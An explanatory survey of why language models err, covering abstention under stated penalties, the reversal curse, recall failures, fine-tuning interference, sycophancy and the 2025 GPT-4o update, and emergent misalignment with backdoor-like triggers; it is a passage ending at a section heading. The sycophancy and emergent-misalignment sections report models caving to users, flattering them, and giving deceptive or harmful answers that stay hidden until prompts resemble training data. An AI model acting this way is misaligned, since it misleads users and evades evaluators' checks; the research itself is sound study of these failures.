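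Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A model that handles stated penalties well may still misjudge how much an error matters to a particular user. Their scoring also does not account for hedged replies such as "I would guess 1931", which are often more useful than either an unqualified answer or a refusal.

### Stating a penalty as a test

Anyone can check whether a model adjusts its guessing to the stakes by asking it questions with known answers, including obscure ones, first with no scoring rule and then with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. For a penalty of 3, the tester might tell the model that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0, so it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Asking the model to answer only if it knows is too vague, because that doesn't specify how sure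 it should be.

Kalai and colleagues ran part of this test on two smaller models. Under ordinary prompts, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. With an instruction that only correct answers counted, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and abstained on 1.5%. It now beat o4-mini, which scored 20.2% under the same instruction. Under ordinary prompts, 43% of GPT-5-mini's answers were right, but only about 9% of the extra answers were, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

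The tester should check both the number of abstentions and the accuracy of the remaining answers. If both rise as the penalty for wrong answers increases, the model is withholding its weaker guesses. If abstentions rise but the remaining answers are no more accurate, it is declining questions more or less at random. A negative score means it still answers too often, whatever the trend.

If a model keeps giving a wrong answer even at L = 9, asking the question several more times in separate conversations helps explain why. Different answers, like the three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3, suggest that the model is guessing and not adjusting to the penalty. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, it may have learned a common error from its training text. A penalty will do little to stop such an error, because the model assigns it a high probability. Semantic entropy refines this comparison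 of repeated answers by grouping them by meaning.

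## Why can a model know a fact in one form and miss it in another?

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the fact. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Abstaining on the second question would have avoided an error, but the user would still have missed a fact that the model could state in another form.

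### Learning a fact in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave this failure its name and tested it on invented people, whom no model could have met in training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Some facts always had the description first and others always had the name first, with 30 wordings for each fact. The researchers then asked about the facts in both directions, using new wordings:

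| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% figure is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match and so was stricter on long descriptions than on names. Exact matching could also hide partial learning, so the researchers checked the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. When the model had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and including other facts in both orders in the training data did not help.

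Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. They then took the 1,573 child-parent pairs it had produced and asked it to name the child of each parent. GPT-4 gave the right name at least once in ten tries for only 33% of the pairs.

This comparison is weaker evidence because the web probably has far more pages about celebrities than about their parents, and several people may share a parent's name. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal personal information, though Llama models without post-training showed the same gap.

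Models that fail to reverse a fact learned in training can almost always reverse it when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put each statement about an invented person into the prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked for the reverse. GPT-3 models of every size got 97 to 100% right.

### Why the training signal runs one way

A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

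P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Training raises the probability of the film given the name, but the model never practises predicting the name from the film. The sentence with the film first is a different text, and the training objective does not link its probability to that of the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) treats this one-way signal as part of the reason a model can miss the reversed fact.

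A good learner could still make the connection, since people often state the same fact in both orders. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each training step adds information about the film to the model's representation of the name, but need not add information about the name to the representation of the film.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this account by changing what small models had to predict. They showed the models many facts in both orders and others in only one order, then tested them on the reverse of the latter. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction scored close to 0% on these reverse questions. Masked training, in which the model fills in a hidden part of a sentence, worked much better. On invented celebrities, BERT-Large reached 86.4% this way, and Gemma 3 4B reached 45.0% with a related method. Both scored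 0% when the researchers never hid the names. This supports the one-way account, because the models needed practice in predicting the name.

Fixing this failure may mean teaching the model a second fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a fact and its reverse had very different internal representations. A linear probe detected no simple link between them, though a more complicated link remains possible. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) makes a related conjecture that a model represents a person in its lower layers as the subject of a sentence and in its upper layers as a predicted answer, and fails to connect the two.

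More training text does not necessarily fix the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that it persists even with trillions of training tokens because a few things are mentioned very often and most things rarely, so many facts hardly ever appear in the reverse order. They found that also training models on reversed text, with names kept intact, greatly improved performance on reverse questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a one-billion-parameter model's score from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data. Next-token models can therefore at least partly overcome the problem.

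### Reverse questions in newer models

More recent models still show the gap, but it is smaller. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for the item that comes second in the source text, in this case the club, and a reverse question asks for the band. They first checked whether each model could supply the second item when given the original passage leading up to it. For the facts GPT-5 could complete this way, it correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions without written reasoning. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions.

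These figures are not comparable with the near-zero scores for invented people. A Wikipedia fact may well appear elsewhere on the web in the opposite order, so the training text probably stated some of the facts in the order the reverse questions used.

In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine models found them easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a multiple-choice question puts "Oasis" in the prompt, so the model can recall the club from the band, which is the direction it learned, and check that club against the question. Written reasoning could work the same way if the model lists several bands and checks each one. Neither result shows that a model can recall the band directly from the club.

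The study shows that many errors are failures of recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95 to 98% of the facts in their original context, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as recalled only if the model correctly answered two direct and two reverse questions about it. When models built for reasoning wrote out steps, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, and at most 20% of those they had apparently not stored.

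### Stored facts that questions do not reach

Even a question in the right direction can fail if the training text always gave the fact in the same wording. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half:

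| Biographies in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, five sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

Repetition did not make up for the lack of variety. One model was trained on the single biographies 540 times and could reproduce them almost perfectly, but it still failed on the questions.

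Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out where in a biography the model had the information. With one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer at most about 2% of the time until just before the text named it. The model had apparently tied the employer to all the preceding details together, such as the birth date and the university, rather than to the person's name. A question like "Which company did Anya Forger work for?" supplies only the name. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost always right before any of the six details had appeared.

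The birth date is a useful check because it always came straight after the name in the single biographies. The model correctly answered 33% of questions about it, a far higher share than for most other details.

When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording of biographies for only some of the people, accuracy rose for the rest as well. When they mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with one biography per person. A model may therefore be able to recall when a bridge opened even if only one web page describes it, because it can learn from better-covered bridges to connect an opening year with a name.

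### Joining two facts without writing them down

A question may also need two pieces of knowledge that the model can state separately. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li used a model that could give nearly everyone's birth month and university subject. They assigned each of 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, then fine-tuned the model on questions that required a fact about a person and one further step. In some runs the model wrote the month or subject first, and in others it had to answer at once. The table gives accuracy on people whose questions were not in the training set:

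| Question | Guessing | At once, 10,000 people in training | At once, 50,000 people | Fact written first, 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even month? | 50.0% | 75.9% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 65.4% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Whose subject is luckier? | 50.5% | 52.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how many points? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The model could learn the questions about months without written steps, but it needed thousands of examples to sort twelve months into odd and even. For the questions about subjects, even 50,000 people were not enough. The last column shows that the model learned the luckiness scores, so it failed to combine them with the facts about people. Practice with written steps hardly helped when the model then had to answer without them, and it scored 55.0% on the third question.

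Once the model writes down the first fact, that fact becomes part of its input. The model can then start the next step from "Communications" instead of having to find it and use it within a single pass through the layers.

Other researchers have found similar failures with questions that chain two facts, such as "In which country was the composer of this opera born?" *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that models often fail on the joined question even when they answer both parts correctly. Studies of their inner layers found that a model may identify the linking item, here the composer, but not use it in later layers.

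However, models can sometimes make the connection without writing it out. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), Gemma 2 27B solved puzzles that link two facts through an item the prompt never mentions. It reached high accuracy with 20 worked examples in the prompt, though it needed more examples than for single-fact puzzles.

Allen-Zhu and Li also asked GPT-4 which of two celebrities was born earlier, without letting it write out intermediate steps. It could state the individual birth dates, but its comparisons were right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950 and only 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that the second group had fewer examples in the training data. A simpler explanation is that dates within one decade are harder to compare because they are closer together.

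### When the right answer is an unlikely text

Even when a question requires only a rule and no stored fact, the wording of the correct answer can affect whether a model finds it. For example, a cipher might replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet. "Uif dbu tmfqu" then decodes to "the cat slept", and "dbu uif tmfqu" decodes to "cat the slept". The rule and the letters are the same, but the second answer is very unlikely English.

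Suppose a model's decoding of the second message favours "cat the slept" over "the cat slept" by 100 to 1, but its training on English text favours "the cat slept" by 10,000 to 1. If the model multiplies these odds, it will favour the wrong answer, "the cat slept", by 100 to 1. McCoy and colleagues predicted this kind of error in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They reasoned that next-word prediction makes a model sensitive to how probable an answer is, even when the task has only one correct answer. They expected the probability of the question to have a weaker effect. They tested several models and found limitations that they attribute to next-word prediction.

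McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the tests on o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It did better than older models but was still more accurate on probable examples, so written steps reduced the effect without removing it. It also used fewer reasoning tokens on probable examples. Because o1 is an early model, the result is weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

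### Do people have the same trouble?

People also recall some things better in one direction. Most find the alphabet harder to recite backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several psychological studies in which backward recall was harder. Calderon and colleagues compare the multiple-choice results to a person recognising a name they could not produce. On this view, the reversal curse is an ordinary property of memory, and it would be unfair to treat it as a special defect of language models.

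The comparison with people is reasonable for memorised sequences. GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time, and few human readers would do well at the second task either. The comparison is less convincing for the invented celebrities. Someone who had learned from 30 differently worded sentences that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film would probably do better than chance at naming the film's director. The models did no better than chance, and Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark. But they did not give people the same test, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

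### Asking forwards, backwards and in parts

A first test of whether a model lacks a fact or only misses it in one form is to ask for the fact in both directions, with web search and, where possible, written reasoning switched off. For the bridge, the questions might be "When did this bridge open?" and "Which road bridge in this town opened in 1931?" The reverse question must name the town so that it has only one correct answer. Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times and counted it as answered if more than half of the gradable replies were right.

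If the model fails in both directions, it may still have stored the fact. To check, the tester can paste a passage that probably appeared in the training text, cut it off just before the year, and let the model continue. A correct continuation suggests that the model has stored the year but does not recall it when asked ordinary questions. The rest of the passage must not give the year away, or the model may work it out from the context.

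For a question with two steps, such as whether the bridge is older than the town hall, the tester should ask for each year separately, then for a direct comparison, and then for the comparison with both years written out first. If the model gets only the direct comparison wrong, it has the facts but does not combine them without written steps.

The last test is to repeat the failed question with the fact in the prompt, as with the trusted document about the bridge. Ciphers and similar tasks have no fact to supply, so the equivalent test is to have the model decode an ordinary sentence and a jumbled version of the same words. A model that decodes only the ordinary sentence is probably relying on what usually comes next in English.

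## How can training teach a model more than its examples say?

Training a model on something else can make it lose a fact it used to recall. Each fine-tuning example shows the right response to one prompt, but training on it changes the model's weights, which also affects responses to other prompts. Training can therefore cause errors on subjects that none of its examples mention.

### New facts that damage old ones

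Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to add knowledge, such as facts about a company's products. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested how this affects the model's existing knowledge in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 each short question 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt and sampling some answers at random. They counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong.

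They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and these examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes, it had memorised the whole training set and did worse on other questions. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the test facts the model had originally known best fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% after 50 passes.

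Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from training. Learning where a place is, for example, could make the model worse at naming an organisation's founder. For every 10% of the training set that consisted of previously unknown facts the model had learned, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points on the trained types of question and 0.3 points on the others.

Gekhman and colleagues suspect that the model learns a habit of answering without any basis in what it knows, much as scoring that rewards guesses would encourage. In one test they replaced the answers to all the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The shares below follow from their figures for a training set that was half unknown:

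| Training answers for unknown facts | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels removed more than half of the wrong answers, at the cost of some correct ones.

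This study used a single model, but others have since found similar effects. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites work confirming them for long answers and for ordinary instruction data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result in three Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers left the new facts out.

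Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a habit of guessing is the main cause. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had place-like names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If unfamiliar facts taught the model to guess, both kinds should lower accuracy. If the model were running out of capacity, only the number of facts should matter. But a million place-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million codes lowered it by at most 4.

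Their explanation is interference between similar names. To a first approximation, learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the model's score for "Greece" as the country of Milan by

η × a × ρ

where η is the size of the training step, a depends on the answers involved, and ρ is the similarity between the model's internal representations of Bergadena and Milan. Milan moves to Greece, as it were, once the accumulated changes lift that score above the score for Italy. No training example mentioned Milan. In experiments with 10,000 invented places, names that were part word and part code did an intermediate amount of damage, as the formula predicts. It predicts only the order of the results, not their size.

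These results are strong evidence against the idea that the model lacks room for new facts. They are weaker evidence against a habit of guessing, because a model could learn to guess only about names that look like places. Interference between place names also doesn't easily explain why errors spread to questions about founders. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a study in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the same way as the unfamiliar examples in their training data, as we would expect from a learned habit. Interference and a habit of guessing may both contribute to the errors.

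Most of this damage can be avoided. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On a public set of ordinary instructions, where new facts are only incidental, the drop was 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning and 1.7 with the penalty.

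### From ratings to a habit of agreeing

Post-training can also make a model sycophantic, meaning that it adjusts its answers to the user's views at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation is that the people who rate replies sometimes favour agreement over accuracy. Suppose a user writes that a bridge opened in 1930, and the model drafts one reply that agrees and another that gives the correct year, 1931. A rater who can't check the date may prefer the first. Developers use many such choices to train a preference model, a program that predicts which reply a person would choose. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. The rated conversations cover many subjects, and the preferred replies may have little in common except agreement, so the training strengthens a general tendency to agree rather than a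 belief about one bridge.

Training can amplify a slight bias in the ratings. Suppose raters choose the agreeable reply in 56% of comparisons between otherwise equal replies. A standard preference model then scores it higher by d = ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. Its ideal solution multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(d/β). With β = 0.1, odds of 1 to 1 become about 11 to 1, so the model would agree 92% of the time. Real training doesn't fully reach this solution, and it rewards other qualities too.

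In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether human raters favoured replies that agreed with the user, using 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choice. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and raters also favoured truthful replies. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

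In the same study, five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all showed sycophancy. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then changed its answer to India when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 said it had made a mistake on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

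Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2, which scored a persuasive reply endorsing a misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. The comparison favoured the persuasive reply, which the researchers had picked from 4,096 attempts. Against corrections that explained the error, the sycophantic reply scored higher only 45% of the time, even on the hardest misconceptions. Selecting replies with this preference model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, while reinforcement learning increased two. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the ratings can't have been the only cause.

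### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the system prompt the following Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the problem to a combination of changes in the update, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

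OpenAI did not test the update for sycophancy before release. Scores on standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The users' approval was weak evidence, because people are likely to give good ratings to a model that agrees with them.

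The case fits the rating account well, but OpenAI has not published a comparison of versions with and without the thumbs-up reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed by itself.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Researchers can check the rating account more directly in models whose developers release checkpoints, the copies saved at different points in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table averages their results over the three models:

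| Test | Pretrained | After sample answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates or spares the user in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the models' final level of agreement with users' opinions was in place before preference training. The biggest later rise was in OLMo 3, where agreement went up by 11.7 points in a last stage that rewarded checkable results rather than human approval.

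However, other language models that had been through preference training wrote many of the sample answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings may have influenced the answers indirectly. In the preference data for all three models, the chosen replies also matched an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more closely than the rejected ones did. The study is good evidence that a model can become sycophantic without preference training of its own, but it doesn't rule out an indirect influence from human ratings.

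Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that part of the dispute comes from treating two behaviours as one. They gave 13 checkpoints multiple-choice questions preceded by claims such as "I think the answer is B". Even models with only pretraining shifted their answers towards the claim, and they shifted further when it came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. Models seem to learn this deference from ordinary text, where an expert's claim is often some evidence of the truth.

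When the user objected to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most pretrained models kept their answers, especially firm ones. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from, and most still changed some of their firmest answers. In Tülu 3, the tendency to give way was strongest after training on sample answers, and preference training reduced it.

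The high first figure in Yang and colleagues' table seems to conflict with this, but the objections in that study escalated to detailed justifications and citations, so a pretrained model may have been deferring to claims in the prompt. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) also found that three proposed kinds of sycophancy had distinct internal representations, although the replies looked alike. A single score for sycophancy probably hides such differences.

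All these checkpoints come from fairly small open models. The developers of the largest commercial models do not release the intermediate versions needed for the same comparison.

### Old bird names and a new telegraph

Fine-tuning can also change answers that have no obvious connection to the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists other triggers, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

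The effect extends to honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data lowered its score on MASK, Ren and colleagues' test of lying under pressure, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding the original model's internal pattern for honesty raised the score to at least 74.6%, so the fine-tuned model could evidently still produce honest answers.

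Fine-tuning a model on a harmless task can change its answers on unrelated subjects. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues (December 2025), describes a model fine-tuned to give outdated names for birds. The model then answered some questions on other subjects as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

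The fine-tuning data contains only lists of birds, with no mention of telegraphs. The model learned about the telegraph in pretraining, which also covers later inventions. Fine-tuning apparently changed the period from which the model answered, and so changed what counted as "recent". As a result, the model gave a present-day user a false answer that would have been true in the 1840s.

### Why the lesson spreads

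The bird examples fit two patterns equally well. One is "use old names for birds", and the other is "answer as someone would have in the nineteenth century". A simple calculation shows why the examples cannot decide between them:

odds after training = odds before training × P(examples | broad pattern) / P(examples | narrow pattern)

If both patterns predict the old bird names equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change from what they were after pretraining. If the training set also contains 20 modern answers on other subjects, and the narrow pattern always predicts a modern answer while the broad one does so half the time, the fraction becomes (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. Neural networks do not actually carry out this calculation, but it illustrates how a dataset that is too narrow fails to rule out the broad pattern. It does not explain why a model would prefer that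 pattern.

One proposed reason is that a broad pattern is easier to learn than a narrow one. Soligo and colleagues, cited in *Knowingly Wrong*, make this argument for emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This is mild support, since their schedules may have missed a narrow solution.

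Another proposal is that the model learns a whole persona, such as a malicious adviser or a Victorian naturalist, and picks up its other traits along with the trained one. In pretraining text, people who use old bird names tend to have old views of technology too. The persona account explains two results that narrow data alone does not. Betley, Tan and colleagues found no emergent misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but it no longer implied a malicious author. In the bird-name study, Betley, Cocola and colleagues also trained a model on harmless personal details that matched Hitler's biography, and it began to answer as Hitler.

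Experiments on the models' internals are compatible with this account. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single internal direction, a fixed pattern of changes to the model's numbers, controls emergent misalignment. Adding it to an ordinary model made up to 50% of responses misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model stopped the behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that models trained on different narrow datasets developed nearly the same direction. This shows that the models share a broad internal feature, but that feature could be a general tendency to give bad answers just as easily as a character.

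The explanations fit together fairly well. A narrow dataset does not rule out the broad pattern, and a persona is one form that pattern can take. A model that already has the persona from pretraining may learn to adopt it more easily than it would learn a rule that applies only to birds. The security-class result is the best reason to think that the implied speaker matters. It is less certain how far this applies to the telegraph answer, because a model would give much the same replies whether it had adopted a nineteenth-century persona or assumed a nineteenth-century date.

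### Testing what a training stage changed

The most direct test is to ask the checkpoints from before and after a training stage the same questions. Anyone who fine-tunes a model can keep the earlier copy. The tester should compare individual answers as well as totals, because new correct answers can hide the loss of old ones. Fine-tuning a second copy without the suspect examples also helps. In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, this control showed that the damage came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning alone.

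Leaving out a checkpoint can reverse the conclusion about what a training stage did. Training SmolLM3 on sample answers more than doubled the rate at which it gave up correct answers, from 24.5% to 53.4%. Yang and colleagues could see this because they had a checkpoint from between pretraining and that stage. Compared only with the 65.9% rate after pretraining, 53.4% would have looked like an improvement.

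To test for sycophancy, one can ask a model when the bridge opened, first without stating an opinion, then with "I think it was 1930" added and, in a separate conversation, "I think it was 1931". A control should also mention 1930 without endorsing it. Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor's statement in its favour, so part of any change in the answer may not be sycophancy. A user's opinion may also rest on a false assumption in the question, which needs a separate test.

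Counting how often a model switches to a suggested answer can mislead as a measure of sycophancy, because the count also depends on how firmly the model held its original answers. Yao and colleagues measure firmness as the log of the probability of the model's answer divided by that of the suggested one. If a model gives 60% to 1931 and 20% to 1930, its lead is ln 3, or 1.1, so a suggestion that reduces the lead by 1.5 changes the answer. If a second model gives them 90% and 2%, its lead is 3.8, and the same reduction leaves the answer in place. The second model looks less sycophantic, but the suggestion shifts its log ratio just as much. It would also be harder to correct if its first answer were wrong.

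The tester should then object to both right and wrong answers, without giving a reason. A model that reconsiders well should give up its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. If it gives up both at the same rate, it is probably just complying.

To find an effect like the telegraph answer, a tester has to ask questions far from the training data. For a model fine-tuned on old bird names, these might cover recent inventions, current governments and medical advice. A second copy of the model, trained on the modern names of the same birds, can show whether the old names caused the change. The tester should also phrase these questions like the training examples. *Knowingly Wrong* cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in other data, or further training on harmless examples, hid emergent misalignment from general tests. The misaligned answers came back when the prompt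 resembled the original training data.

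## What happens when a question has more than one meaning?

A model can also give a wrong answer because the question is ambiguous. If someone asks when "the bridge" opened, a model that can recall the opening years of a hundred bridges must still identify which one the person means.

### Four faults that look alike

A question is ambiguous if it can be understood in more than one way. "Who played Annie?" has several correct answers, because different actresses played the role in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives this example and also describes ambiguity of scope. The answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

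A question can also have a clear meaning but lack a fact that the answer depends on. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" No one can answer this without knowing how many snowballs Jay wants and how fast he makes them. Ambiguity and missing information overlap, since "Who was the president?" could count as either.

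Other questions contain a false assumption. One test question in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) is what year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. Any year would be wrong, so a useful reply corrects the assumption.

Finally, a model may answer differently when only the wording or layout of a question changes. For example, it may choose a different option when a multiple-choice question labels its options (1), (2) and (3) instead of A, B and C, even though the right option stays the same. The question's meaning is clear, so asking the user to clarify it would not help.

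### What a guess costs

Suppose 60% of the people who ask "When did the United States enter the war?" mean the Second World War, 30% mean the First and 10% mean the Korean War. A model that can give all three dates correctly, but always answers for the most common meaning, would be right 60% of the time. Training it on more history would not improve that. Choosing a war at random in the same proportions would be worse, because the answer would be right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time.

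| Reply | Askers who get the date they wanted | Cost to the asker |
|---|---|---|
| "1941" | 60% | The other 40% may not notice that they have the wrong war |
| "1941, for the Second World War" | 60% | A few more words, but the other 40% can see the mismatch |
| The dates for both world wars | 90% | One extra date to read |
| All three dates | 100% | Two extra dates to read |
| "Which war do you mean?" | 100% | A second message from everyone, including the 60% whom a guess would have served |

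Asking the user to clarify is better than guessing if the extra message is less than 40% as bad as a wrong answer. If 95% of askers meant the same war, the message would have to be less than 5% as bad. Answering for each meaning is the best option for dates because it adds so little text. It is much less attractive for computer programs, since three programs take a long time to read and only one is useful.

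### Ambiguity and false assumptions in real questions

In *AmbigQA* (2020), Min, Michael and colleagues found that more than half of the questions in a standard collection of Google searches were ambiguous. They built a set of 14,042 questions and asked models to find every plausible answer and rewrite the question to fit each answer. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposed asking the user a clarifying question instead, and supplied one for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions.

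In a sample that Su and Cardie drew from AmbigQA, each ambiguous question could be read as 4.3 more specific questions on average. But annotators who look for every possible reading will find some that hardly anyone asking has in mind, so the share of searches that confuse a model is probably smaller than half.

False assumptions are common too. *CREPE* (2022) found them in 25% of questions on online forums. It argues that a model can answer such questions by identifying and correcting the false assumption, whereas earlier work had classed them as unanswerable.

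A model that checks every assumption will sometimes object to a sound question. According to *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, weak checking makes models worse at answering questions in general. Suppose a model catches 80% of false assumptions but also objects to 10% of sound questions. On a forum where 25 questions in 100 contain a false assumption, it corrects 20 and wrongly objects to seven or eight. If only 2 in 100 contain a false assumption, it corrects one or two and wrongly objects to about ten.

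### Do models notice ambiguity and ask?

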